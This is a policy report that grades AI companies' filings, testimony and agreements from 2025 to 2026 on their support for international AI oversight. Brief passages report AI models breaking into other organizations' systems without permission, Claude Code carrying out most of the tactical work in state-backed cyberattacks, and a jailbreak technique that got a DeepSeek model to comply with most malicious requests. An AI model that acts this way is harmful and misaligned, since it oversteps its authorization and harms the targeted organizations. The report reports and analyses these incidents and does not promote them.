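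### Anthropic's tests and chip agreements

Anthropic (2025) based its reply on a forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work through complex tasks for days or weeks. Trump would still be in office, so his administration would have to deal with the consequences.

Anthropic first asked that the government be able to test AI systems, both American and foreign, for national security dangers. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that had signed voluntary testing agreements with several companies, and to have secure computers and expert staff for the work. As evidence of the need, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It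 also reported that DeepSeek's R1, a freely available Chinese model, answered most of its testers' questions about biological weapons, even when they made their bad intentions clear. Anthropic did not think R1 was dangerous yet, but thought a more capable model that answered such questions as readily might be.

Anthropic also proposed that, if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". Neither OpenAI nor Google asked for this. The government would first need the means to collect and weigh that evidence, so the requirement would not have taken effect soon. It would still have been compulsory oversight, and the administration receiving the proposal had just repealed a milder version. The proposal scores 0 on the scale because it concerns only the United States.

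Anthropic wanted tighter chip export controls, the opposite of what OpenAI wanted. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that threshold lowered. It also wanted the US to block sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that was still very good at running models.

One of its chip proposals is difficult to grade. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the US before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to:

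1. align their export controls with American ones;
2. take security measures against smuggling to China;
3. stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

These agreements score 0 because they would regulate who can buy hardware, and a country that signed could still develop any AI model it liked, however dangerous. Amodei's export controls of January 2026 scored 0 for the same reason, and it would be inconsistent to count agreements that enforce such controls as international oversight of AI. Judged only by their legal form, the agreements might reach step 5, since they would bind states and a country that refused would lose access to the chips.

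Anthropic's filing scores 1 because of a less conspicuous request, that AI companies work with American intelligence agencies and their "Five Eyes" partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities. This counts as shared assessment, although the adversaries would not take part.

### Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations

On March 10, four days after Anthropic filed, Amodei gave an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argued for chip export controls, government testing of models and more help against industrial spies. These are all national measures, so they score 0.

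Each point from the interview is also in Anthropic's filing, which devoted one section to export controls, another to testing and a third to the security of AI laboratories. The security section included faster security clearances, new standards for protecting data centers, and channels through which companies and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats. The result is "repeated", though the filing is slightly more international than the interview because of the Five Eyes proposal.

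The match between the interview and the filing is limited evidence of consistency, because Anthropic had already published the filing and a chief executive is unlikely to contradict his company's position within a week. The filing itself is better evidence, because it uses Amodei's description of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and refers officials to his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*.

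In that essay he had suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure its chip supply, keep chips from adversaries and use its lead to win over other countries. The filing includes most of the chip policy but does not propose a coalition. The difference is real, but the 2024 coalition was mainly a strategy for winning and would not have overseen its members' AI development. He added compatible safety rules to the idea only in June 2026.

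### Google's "home government" tests

Google came closest to proposing international rules for AI models, but its proposal would also have kept foreign inspectors out. The third part of Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is about promoting "pro-innovation approaches" abroad. Google first recommends that the US support existing technical standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. It does so partly because widely accepted standards discourage foreign governments from creating their own tests as a condition of entering their markets.

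Google wanted more for the most advanced models. It said the US should work with "aligned countries" on new international standards and "drive global alignment around risk thresholds". A risk threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a chemical weapon, at which extra precautions begin. If several governments agreed on those levels, they would have common safety standards for frontier AI. Google's proposal is therefore a clear step 2, and it deals with the models themselves, which OpenAI's compact did not.

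The next sentences describe who would do the testing:

1. A company whose model has abilities critical to national security works with its home government on a narrow set of scientific tests.
2. Other countries agree to accept the results.
3. The company can then sell the model in those countries without further government evaluations, an arrangement that Google called "test once, run everywhere".

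This resembles the mutual recognition of safety certificates that Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed in 2023. There is a good case for it, because a dozen governments repeating the same tests would waste the time of scarce experts, and each extra test of a model's ability to help with weapons creates another group of people who know the answer. But mutual recognition of aircraft certificates works because no airliner can fly passengers without one, whereas Google wanted the Commerce Department to create "voluntary" evaluations. Other countries would be giving up their own checks in exchange for tests that an American company could decline, although a company that declined would presumably lose the benefit of recognition.

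Meyer fairly described Google's proposal as a norm under which only a company's home government could "deeply evaluate its models". Most countries have no frontier developer of their own, so they would depend almost entirely on Washington's judgment. Google's short blog post about the filing left out this proposal, the most important international one in the document, and mentioned only "protocols and benchmarks" to be developed with aligned countries.

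In its response, Google wanted the US to oppose foreign disclosure rules that would force companies to reveal trade secrets, and cited the EU's as an example. It said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". It also asked American diplomats to discourage foreign measures that restrict AI, and to argue for international frameworks that reflect American values at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

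A month earlier, Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an IAEA-like body to monitor unsafe AGI projects (step 4). Such a body sends outside inspectors into a country to check what its government and companies report, whereas testing by a company's home government requires other countries to trust that government's account.

Google's filing counts as "weakened" because the common risk thresholds in it serve some of the same purpose as an IAEA-like monitor, but are a weaker measure. It comes close to "opposed" because Google objected to checkpoints on the development of AI models, and an IAEA-like monitor would surely be one. However, that objection was about national regulators, and Google never mentioned an international agency.

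Most of the usual excuses for Google's silence on the body Hassabis proposed are weak. Google used only 12 of its 15 allowed pages and wrote a whole section on international policy. Hassabis proposed the body for AGI, but Google itself cited "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" as a reason for new federal efforts. The best explanation in Google's favor is that the company and its laboratory have separate roles. The filing is in Google's name, no individual signed it, and Hassabis does not run the parent company. If that explanation is right, his proposal was never Google's policy, which would be useful for governments to know when they hear him make it.

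### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft was slower to publish its response, but two days before the deadline, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported from a summary that the company wanted faster data center permits, a stronger electricity grid, worker training and access to data. Microsoft also asked for better protection against AI fraud and support for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government.

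After the government released all the comments in April, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* listed much the same priorities. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, draws on the filing itself. It adds that Microsoft argued for voluntary, industry-led standards and complained that conflicting regulations divert money from innovation to compliance.

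Smith addressed foreign policy separately, in a blog post about the diffusion rule. According to Meyer, Microsoft, like OpenAI, wanted more countries in the top tier. It also wanted better enforcement of the requirement that the most advanced chips go only into data centers certified by the US government. Without that enforcement, Chinese companies could rent computing power from small operators in Asia and the Middle East that did little to vet their customers. This is export policy, so it scores 0.

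None of these accounts mentions the mutual recognition that Smith wanted in 2023, almost two years earlier. Microsoft's response may still include the proposal, since a short summary could easily omit a paragraph on international standards, so its grade of 0 is provisional.

Meta spent most of its reply defending "open" models, which anyone can download and adapt. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, it argued that export controls on these models would take America out of the AI race with China. It thought Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would then set the standard. Meta also asked for an executive order declaring that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, and for federal agencies to use open models.

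Zuckerberg had made the same case in public without asking for any international arrangement, so Meta had no such proposal to leave out of its submission. The company's public and written positions appear to agree, and neither comes close to proposing international oversight.

xAI may not have submitted a response. Press comparisons from that spring do not include one, and neither does Dinesh's list of seven large technology companies that replied, although xAI was not among the companies he studied. Elon Musk was then a senior White House adviser to Trump and had less need than his rivals to write to the administration. Without a filing to examine, this section draws no conclusion about xAI.

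### Counting the requests

The count below shows how many of the dozens of proposals in each filing involve other countries' governments. A recommendation is a proposed government action with its own bullet or title. Google's filing is mostly prose, so each proposal with its own heading counts as one recommendation. A recommendation has an international element if it would have the US reach an agreement with other governments, influence their rules or work through an international body. Export controls that the US can impose alone do not count.

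| Company | Pages | Recommendations | With an international element | Highest grade in the filing | Executive's grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 40 | 6 | 2: standards to protect data centers | 3 (Altman, July 2024) | Replaced |
| Anthropic | 10 | 30 | 2 | 1: shared intelligence on adversaries' AI | 0 (Amodei, March 2025) | Repeated |
| Google | 12 | 13 | 3 | 2: common risk thresholds and mutual acceptance of tests | 4 (Hassabis, February 2025) | Weakened |
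| Microsoft | – | – | – | 0, provisional | 2 (Smith, June 2023) | No verdict |
| Meta | – | – | – | 0, provisional | 0 (Zuckerberg, July 2024) | No proposal to look for |

OpenAI's six items are coordinated bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, shared security rules for data centers, help for Tier II governments, advocacy in standards bodies, copyright diplomacy and the compact. Anthropic's two are the agreements against smuggling and the work with Five Eyes partners. Google's three are the standards proposal, the campaign against disclosure rules and the campaign against foreign barriers. Google also said that enforcing export controls takes "robust international engagement", which a lenient grader could count as a fourth.

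The percentages are not worth comparing, because one of Google's headings can cover as much as five of OpenAI's bullets. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as international. If every export measure did, OpenAI's figure would rise from 6 to 16 and Anthropic's from 2 to 5. The method also gives a census question about AI use the same weight as the Compact for AI, and it leaves out Anthropic's conditional call for compulsory tests because it is in an ordinary paragraph.

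Regardless of such choices, only one of the 11 international requests in the three filings, Google's standards proposal, would have governments agree on how dangerous an AI model may become before it needs extra safeguards. The others are about chips, data centers, intelligence, copyright and the rules that foreign governments apply to American companies. None of the three companies asked for a permanent international body, even one without inspectors.

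The companies chose their words for a White House hostile to talk of AI safety, which may explain some of this. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings and not at all in Meta's. OpenAI's filing actually uses it three times, but the word is still rare. Platformer also noted that Anthropic presented AI risks to the administration as matters of national security, and compared the company to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter.

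Companies could still raise international subjects within this framing. Amazon asked the White House to lead global efforts to make AI rules compatible, and the French developer Mistral wanted multinational partnerships, according to PYMNTS. IBM proposed an "AI diplomacy" strategy, Axios reported. Google included common risk thresholds by tying them to market access for American products. A company that wanted an international office for AI safety could have presented it similarly, as a way to spread American standards. Anthropic and Google had room for such a proposal, with five and three pages unused respectively.

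### What the Action Plan adopted

The Trump administration published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Dinesh counts 30 policy goals in it, under the three headings of innovation, infrastructure and international leadership. The third covers international governance bodies in a short passage about countering Chinese influence. The administration complained that too many efforts by organizations such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It also listed ICANN, one of the two models for global AI governance that Altman named in 2024.

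The administration told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for approaches to AI governance that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It did not propose leaving them. Google's request for advocacy at the OECD and elsewhere is the closest match in the company filings, and it used almost the same words about values. OpenAI's request for American representation in standards bodies is also close. The plan does not propose a new international body to oversee AI. On export controls, the administration preferred to seek agreements among allies rather than rely on treaty organizations that include everyone.

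The plan was favorable to OpenAI's trade proposals. The administration wanted to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries that joined an American "AI alliance", an idea that clearly resembles the Compact for AI. Trump signed an order to promote such exports the day the plan came out, one of three that Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes. The companies that wanted relief from state laws got part of what they asked for. Federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding, according to the National Law Review, but only Congress could override those rules altogether.

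Anthropic also welcomed the plan. Its statement in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's response to the request. The overlap is clearest on testing. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The plan did not include the compulsory tests that Anthropic had suggested for the future.

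These matches do not prove that the companies changed the government's mind. Dinesh argues that the similarities cannot be coincidence because the law obliges agencies to consider relevant comments, but that obligation applies when an agency makes a binding rule, and the Action Plan was a strategy. His best evidence is that Meta asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, and the administration committed to exploring one. The request is so specific that officials are unlikely to have thought of it independently. The plan's broad aims are weaker evidence of company influence, because Trump and Vance had been promising deregulation and American dominance before any company filed.

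Google disliked the diffusion rule but wanted a better-funded enforcement agency with modern tools to catch smugglers. OpenAI's Lehane suggested extending the existing export controls to more chips and components. Dinesh is therefore wrong about at least these two companies when he calls the plan's section on enforcing chip export controls a defeat for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and says all three had argued against it.

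In May, the administration announced that it would scrap the diffusion rule, which went further than any of the companies had proposed. The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, about five weeks after Anthropic filed its request on the chip. In July, just over a week before the Action Plan, it told Nvidia that sales could resume.

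## US filings, testimony and agreements since October 2025

In autumn 2025, a few months after the AI Action Plan came out, the White House science office invited comments again, this time on reforming federal rules that hold AI back. Over the next year, the companies' leaders became much more outspoken, and some asked for limits on their own work. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for American policymakers changed much less, but the latest one graded here dates from May 2026, before the most dramatic speeches.

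### OpenAI's second response to the White House

Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI on October 27. Most of his 11 pages cover electricity and the factories and workers needed to supply it. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, so he proposed a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. He also asked for tax credits, faster permits and a strategic reserve of copper and other materials.

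The last of the four chapters covered safety. As in March, Lehane wanted companies to work voluntarily with the government's testing office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in return for protection from state laws on frontier model safety. He also said any new federal rules should not "outpace consensus-based standards", should protect companies that follow recognized standards, and should include expiry dates.

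Some of his requests would have made safety work easier. Export law can treat sharing sensitive technical knowledge with a foreign colleague as an export, so he asked for a general permit for vetted staff who test models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He also asked for legal immunity for companies that test, under strict controls, whether their models would produce child abuse material.

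The filing's only recommendation on international rules for AI was the last of eight about CAISI. Lehane wanted CAISI to "guard against burdensome international regulations" by working with the State Department and others to keep the US well represented in international standards bodies. The filing scores 0 on the oversight scale because he asked for American representation without naming any standard that countries should share. OpenAI's March filing scored 2 for the common security standards in its Compact for AI, which the October filing omits.

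Altman's latest international proposal at that point was his July 2024 op-ed on a US-led coalition (step 3). The result is again "replaced", because Lehane raised international matters for a different purpose, to protect American companies from foreign rules. Lehane came closer to "opposed" than the March filing did. However, he did not object to agencies as such, and "burdensome" leaves room for an international agency that OpenAI would not find burdensome.

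The fall from 2 to 0 is weak evidence of a change in views, because the White House had asked about American rules and the op-ed was 15 months old. The wording is better evidence, because OpenAI raised international regulation without being asked and described it only as a threat. Less than four months later, Altman told an audience in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA.

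### Anthropic's testimony on China

On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified about competition with China before a Senate subcommittee. This report normally treats public testimony as an executive statement, but Chhabra was delivering a prepared text and repeatedly said what "we" at Anthropic believe, so his testimony is better evidence of the company's written position than of his personal opinions.

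Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, made four recommendations:

1. Keep strict export controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 and others close in performance to the best.
2. Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and get allies to match American restrictions.
3. Stop companies headquartered in China from renting computing power abroad or using frontier American models.
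4. Develop voluntary standards for "trusted AI" with allies and partners.

The first three score 0, like Anthropic's earlier chip proposals. The fourth is clearly a step 2. Allied governments could first urge developers to test models before release and to publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Later, the governments could coordinate their regulation.

The standards were partly meant to serve trade. Chhabra's precedent was the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's campaign to keep Chinese suppliers out of allied telecommunications systems. He expected the standards to lead allied markets to prefer American models more strongly. The standards also have value apart from trade, because buyers in any country have reason to want tests for misaligned behavior, and leading Chinese laboratories, as Chhabra pointed out, rarely published them.

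Amodei's public requests around that time were all for national measures, so Anthropic proposed allied safety standards to Congress six months before its chief executive made a similar proposal in public. The result is "repeated" because Chhabra restated Amodei's argument for chip controls and then went further. This case runs against the expectation that companies promise more in speeches than in official settings.

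The testimony contains no proposal for an agreement with China or for verification. Chhabra told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party did not seek "complementarity or coexistence" with the United States, which would leave little to negotiate. He also described attacks on about 30 organizations by a group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. Chhabra used the episode to argue that America must stay ahead, though it could also support a case for a hotline between the two governments.

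### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on May 14, develops the same argument at greater length. It is a policy paper on the company's website rather than a formal filing, but Anthropic published it in its own name and addressed its requests to policymakers.

In the first scenario, the US tightens its controls and by 2028 its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to set the rules for AI. In the second, the controls stay loose and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies on both sides feel pressure to skip safety work, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing.

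Anthropic thought the first outcome was achievable because China was short of chips. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It believed Chinese laboratories kept up by smuggling chips, renting data centers abroad and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It therefore asked for fewer loopholes in the controls on chips and equipment, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI.

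In a short passage on cooperation, Anthropic writes that it "supports international AI safety dialogue with AI experts in China, when possible", and that it thinks such talks can identify shared dangers. This support for dialogue is step 1. However, dialogue is not among the three policy requests, and the paper contains no request for a treaty, an agency or any means of verification. It would score 0 if only the requests counted. Under either score, the paper is less international than Chhabra's testimony because it omits his request for common standards among allies.

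The paper's most important claim for global governance is that productive talks with China are most likely when the US has a large lead. Anthropic reasons that a lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing and spares American companies the pressure of a close race. It also cites evidence that Chinese laboratories need persuading on safety. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

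A serious objection to this claim is that a country that is far behind has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind, and may suspect that talk of safety, like export controls, is meant to hold it back. The history of arms control also fits the claim badly, since the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up in numbers.

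Compared with Amodei's January essay, the paper is "repeated", with the dialogue as a small addition. In May, his company was asking the government to build a lead over China, which helps explain his proposal in September to use some of that lead for safety. He wrote then that democracies could slow down by as much as they were ahead of China without losing out to it.

### A self-regulator for AI companies

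On September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who in July proposed an American organization that would test the most powerful systems before release. It would be funded mostly by the industry so that it could afford top experts and enough computing power.

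The model for the body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA can do this because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body set up by companies alone would have neither advantage, so a member that disliked a test result could leave.

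OpenAI announced a plan, but the companies had not agreed on how to carry it out. As reported, it involves three American companies and no foreign government, so it scores a provisional 0. The score would rise to 2 if companies in other countries adopted the same standards, as Hassabis seems to have hoped in July.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but wrote, "The dispute is over who writes them". He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a fair one for anyone outside the United States. If the body's tests became a condition of doing business, foreign developers would have to pass tests they had not helped design.

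The leaders of all three companies were asking for something broader in public. Amodei's September 12 essay called for common safety standards among companies in all democratic countries, and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international standards eight days after OpenAI announced the plan. The plan is compatible with both requests because an American body could write a first draft of those standards, but it would not satisfy either request by itself.

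### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six company leaders signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The name "Super Intelligence" is misleading, because the accord is about the frontier models that companies already train and sell. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" wherever they used to say "artificial intelligence".

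The six signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Of the six frontier AI companies, only Microsoft is missing from the reported list. Altman and Hassabis, who had made the most ambitious international proposals of any of these companies' leaders, did not sign.

According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

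1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

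The clause on hacking followed disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents during tests.

An auditor who finds a serious fault would report it to the company's own directors. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he planned a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The signatories agreed to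 meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

Detailed press accounts of the accord mention no international clause, so it scores a provisional 0. The week before, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel resembles the incident reporting that Altman and Amodei requested at the UN, but it was a separate arrangement between governments. On the day of the accord, Trump said he had not wanted even this channel: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

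The contrast with Amodei's public position is the largest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarizes his September essay, which ranked possible agreements between the US and its adversaries by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

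The essay scores 2 because Amodei asked governments for an effort to coordinate and presented the ladder's higher steps as increasingly difficult possibilities. It could have scored 5 if he had clearly asked for that speed limit. Still, 17 days later he signed a text that is not reported to include any of the ladder's steps. The outside auditor is also weaker than the independent evaluators in his domestic plan, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

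The other signatories gave up less, at least on paper:

- **OpenAI.** Altman had asked the Security Council for international standards six days earlier, and the accord has standards only among American companies. But he had also said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation before working on safety, and the company had halted the rollout of a new model the day before the signing.
- **Google.** Hassabis wanted an outside body to test the models themselves. Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether a company's controls work, which is a different and easier job.
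- **xAI.** The auditor would watch the company, like the "third-party referee" Musk wanted in 2023, but would raise the alarm only with the board.
- **Meta.** Zuckerberg had made no international proposal that the accord could omit. He told reporters that it was "a start".

None of this shows that the companies opposed an international clause. They agreed the accord jointly with a president who had promised the same day never to stifle AI, so it resembles a trade association's document more than a company's filing. A signature shows what a company was willing to accept. Huang signed two weeks after calling the warnings about AI irresponsible and unscientific, which is a good indication that the accord demanded little. Amodei signaled publicly that he wanted more, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

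Critics more often said that the accord lacked force even within the United States. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. They also note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps. By December 2, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and "no real enforcement".

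### Binding US law and international oversight

The table grades the five documents separately on support for binding American law and support for international oversight, because one does not imply the other. It leaves out anything Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI wrote to US officials on their own in this period, so it supports no conclusion about their filings.

| Document | Date | Binding US rules on AI safety | International grade | Executives' nearest public position |
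|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response to the White House | October 27, 2025 | None; voluntary testing with relief from state laws | 0 | 3 (Altman, July 2024) |
| Anthropic's Senate testimony | December 2, 2025 | None; binding controls on chips and access only | 2 | 0 (Amodei, March 2025) |
| Anthropic's paper on 2028 | May 14, 2026 | None; binding controls on chips and distillation only | 1 | 0 (Amodei, January 2026) |
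| Planned standards body | September 15, 2026 | None; self-regulation | 0, provisional | 2 (Amodei and Altman, September 2026; Hassabis, July 2026) |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | None; law possible later | 0, provisional | 2 (Amodei and Altman, September 2026) |

OpenAI asked for less in writing than Altman had in public, while Anthropic twice asked for slightly more than Amodei had. Both companies' leaders had called for more than the joint projects of September 2026 cover.

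No company asks for a binding American law on the safety of AI models in any document in the table. That is surprising in Anthropic's case, because it told the White House in March 2025 that developers should have to test their systems if evidence of serious danger emerged. Chhabra asked only for voluntary standards, and the 2028 paper contains no safety requirements for American companies. Both were about competition with China, which partly excuses the omission. But by Anthropic's own account the evidence of danger had grown since March, so its condition for mandatory testing was closer to being met.

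In public, Amodei moved the other way. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing on November 30 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". His international grade, however, had not risen since June. Altman's statements in September were more evenly balanced. He welcomed a "federal framework" at home and asked the UN for international standards, but gave little detail on either.

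The two kinds of rule also attract different objections. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only giant companies can afford to follow. His objection concerns the American market, and would apply to an international agency only if its tests were equally expensive for small developers.

"Universal compliance" with an American law would include foreign companies only when they do business in the United States. The law would not reach a model that a Chinese laboratory built and used at home. Covering that model would take an agreement with Beijing, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not request in any of these documents. Starting with national law is still a reasonable approach, because international inspectors would need agreed tests, trained auditors and companies used to letting outsiders in, and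 a strict American law would help to create all three. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the US should act first.

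## Submissions to the UN advisory body and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two main efforts on AI governance since 2023 both invited written comments, but no comment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta has come to light in either. Microsoft did file in a related UN negotiation, and trade associations filed in both of the main efforts. A company could explain saying little about global governance in a White House filing by noting that officials there were mainly interested in American policy. That explanation does not apply at the UN, where the experts who ran the first effort were free to recommend an international agency.

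### An agency on the agenda

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the world should govern AI. According to the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its instructions allowed it to propose "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency".

The members first published an interim report, on December 21, 2023. Its main proposal was a list of seven functions that international institutions should perform, which eTrade for all's *Interim Report* summarizes. The functions cover most of the oversight scale, including regular assessments of AI (step 1), common safety standards (step 2) and binding norms on accountability (step 5).

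The UN took comments until March 31, 2024. At the time, the latest public proposals from Altman and Hassabis both included international inspection or auditing (step 4). The comment period was a very good opportunity for OpenAI and Google to put those proposals in writing.

More than 150 organizations and 100 individuals sent over 250 submissions. At least five of the organizations were industry associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) hoped for "flexible approaches that support AI innovation". USCIB, which represents American companies in international business policy, wanted rules proportionate to risk. ACT | The App Association (2024) also filled in the submission form, and WITSA, a global alliance of technology associations, sent joint comments with the Consumer Technology Association.

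No comment from a frontier AI company is known, but one or more of the six may still have commented. The UN told respondents that it might publish their answers but did not promise to. Companies could also speak to the body's members in person, and the body's 2024 calendar includes a visit to Silicon Valley on April 15.

### Company staff among the members

Three of the body's 39 members worked for frontier AI companies, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was one of the two co-chairs. Natasha Crampton was Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer. The list includes nobody from Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

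All the members served in their personal capacity and stated that the text did not imply endorsement by their employers, so the final report is not evidence that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with it. The members also described the report as a majority consensus that none of them had to accept in full, so readers can't attribute a particular sentence to Manyika, Crampton or Murati as individuals.

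Their membership shows that senior people at three companies knew the UN was considering an agency. If those companies sent no comments, it was not because they had missed the consultation.

### Why the members did not recommend an agency

In September 2024, the members wrote that they did "not currently recommend establishing such an agency". They made seven lighter recommendations instead:

- a scientific panel on AI;
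- a regular policy dialogue;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network for training people and sharing computing power;
- a global fund;
- a framework for training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The report scores a 3 on the oversight scale because the office would coordinate work on AI but not inspect anyone. A strict grader might choose 2, since much of that coordination would be among UN bodies rather than national regulators.

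One reason for the decision was that large international institutions are hard to build in practice. The members also doubted that the usual precedents fit AI. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and governments control much of the material needed to make them. AI weapons would probably be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and companies as well as states have the most powerful systems.

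They also found the comparison with aviation imperfect, because civilian aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones, but general-purpose AI can't easily be divided that way. This is a problem for Smith's safety certificates and Amodei's FAA-style regulator, both of which borrow from aviation.

A UN survey of 348 experts from 68 countries in May 2024 suggests another reason. The experts rated how worried they were about 14 kinds of harm over the next 18 months, on a scale from 1 to 5. Damage to the integrity of information averaged more than 4. Unintended actions by autonomous AI systems and unintended interactions among such systems came last, at about 3. The survey had no question about an agency, but these two harms are the closest to the dangers that led Altman and Hassabis to propose one. The attack on Hugging Face two years later could also fairly be described as an unintended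 interaction among AI agents.

The members left open the possibility of an agency later. They thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". They suggested three possible triggers: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The first resembles Amodei's warning in September 2026 about a swarm of AI agents.

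The plan's weak point is timing. The members warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, so they proposed that experts monitor for one. But the UN took almost two years to hold the first meeting of the policy dialogue they recommended, which only had to bring people together to talk. An agency with inspectors would need a treaty, a budget and trained staff, so the experts would have to identify the danger years in advance.

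### What Microsoft asked the UN for

Microsoft's UN filing was about the Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in September 2024. They committed to hold the Global Dialogue in an annex to the pact, the Global Digital Compact. Microsoft commented around the end of 2023, before the negotiations, and welcomed the new advisory body.

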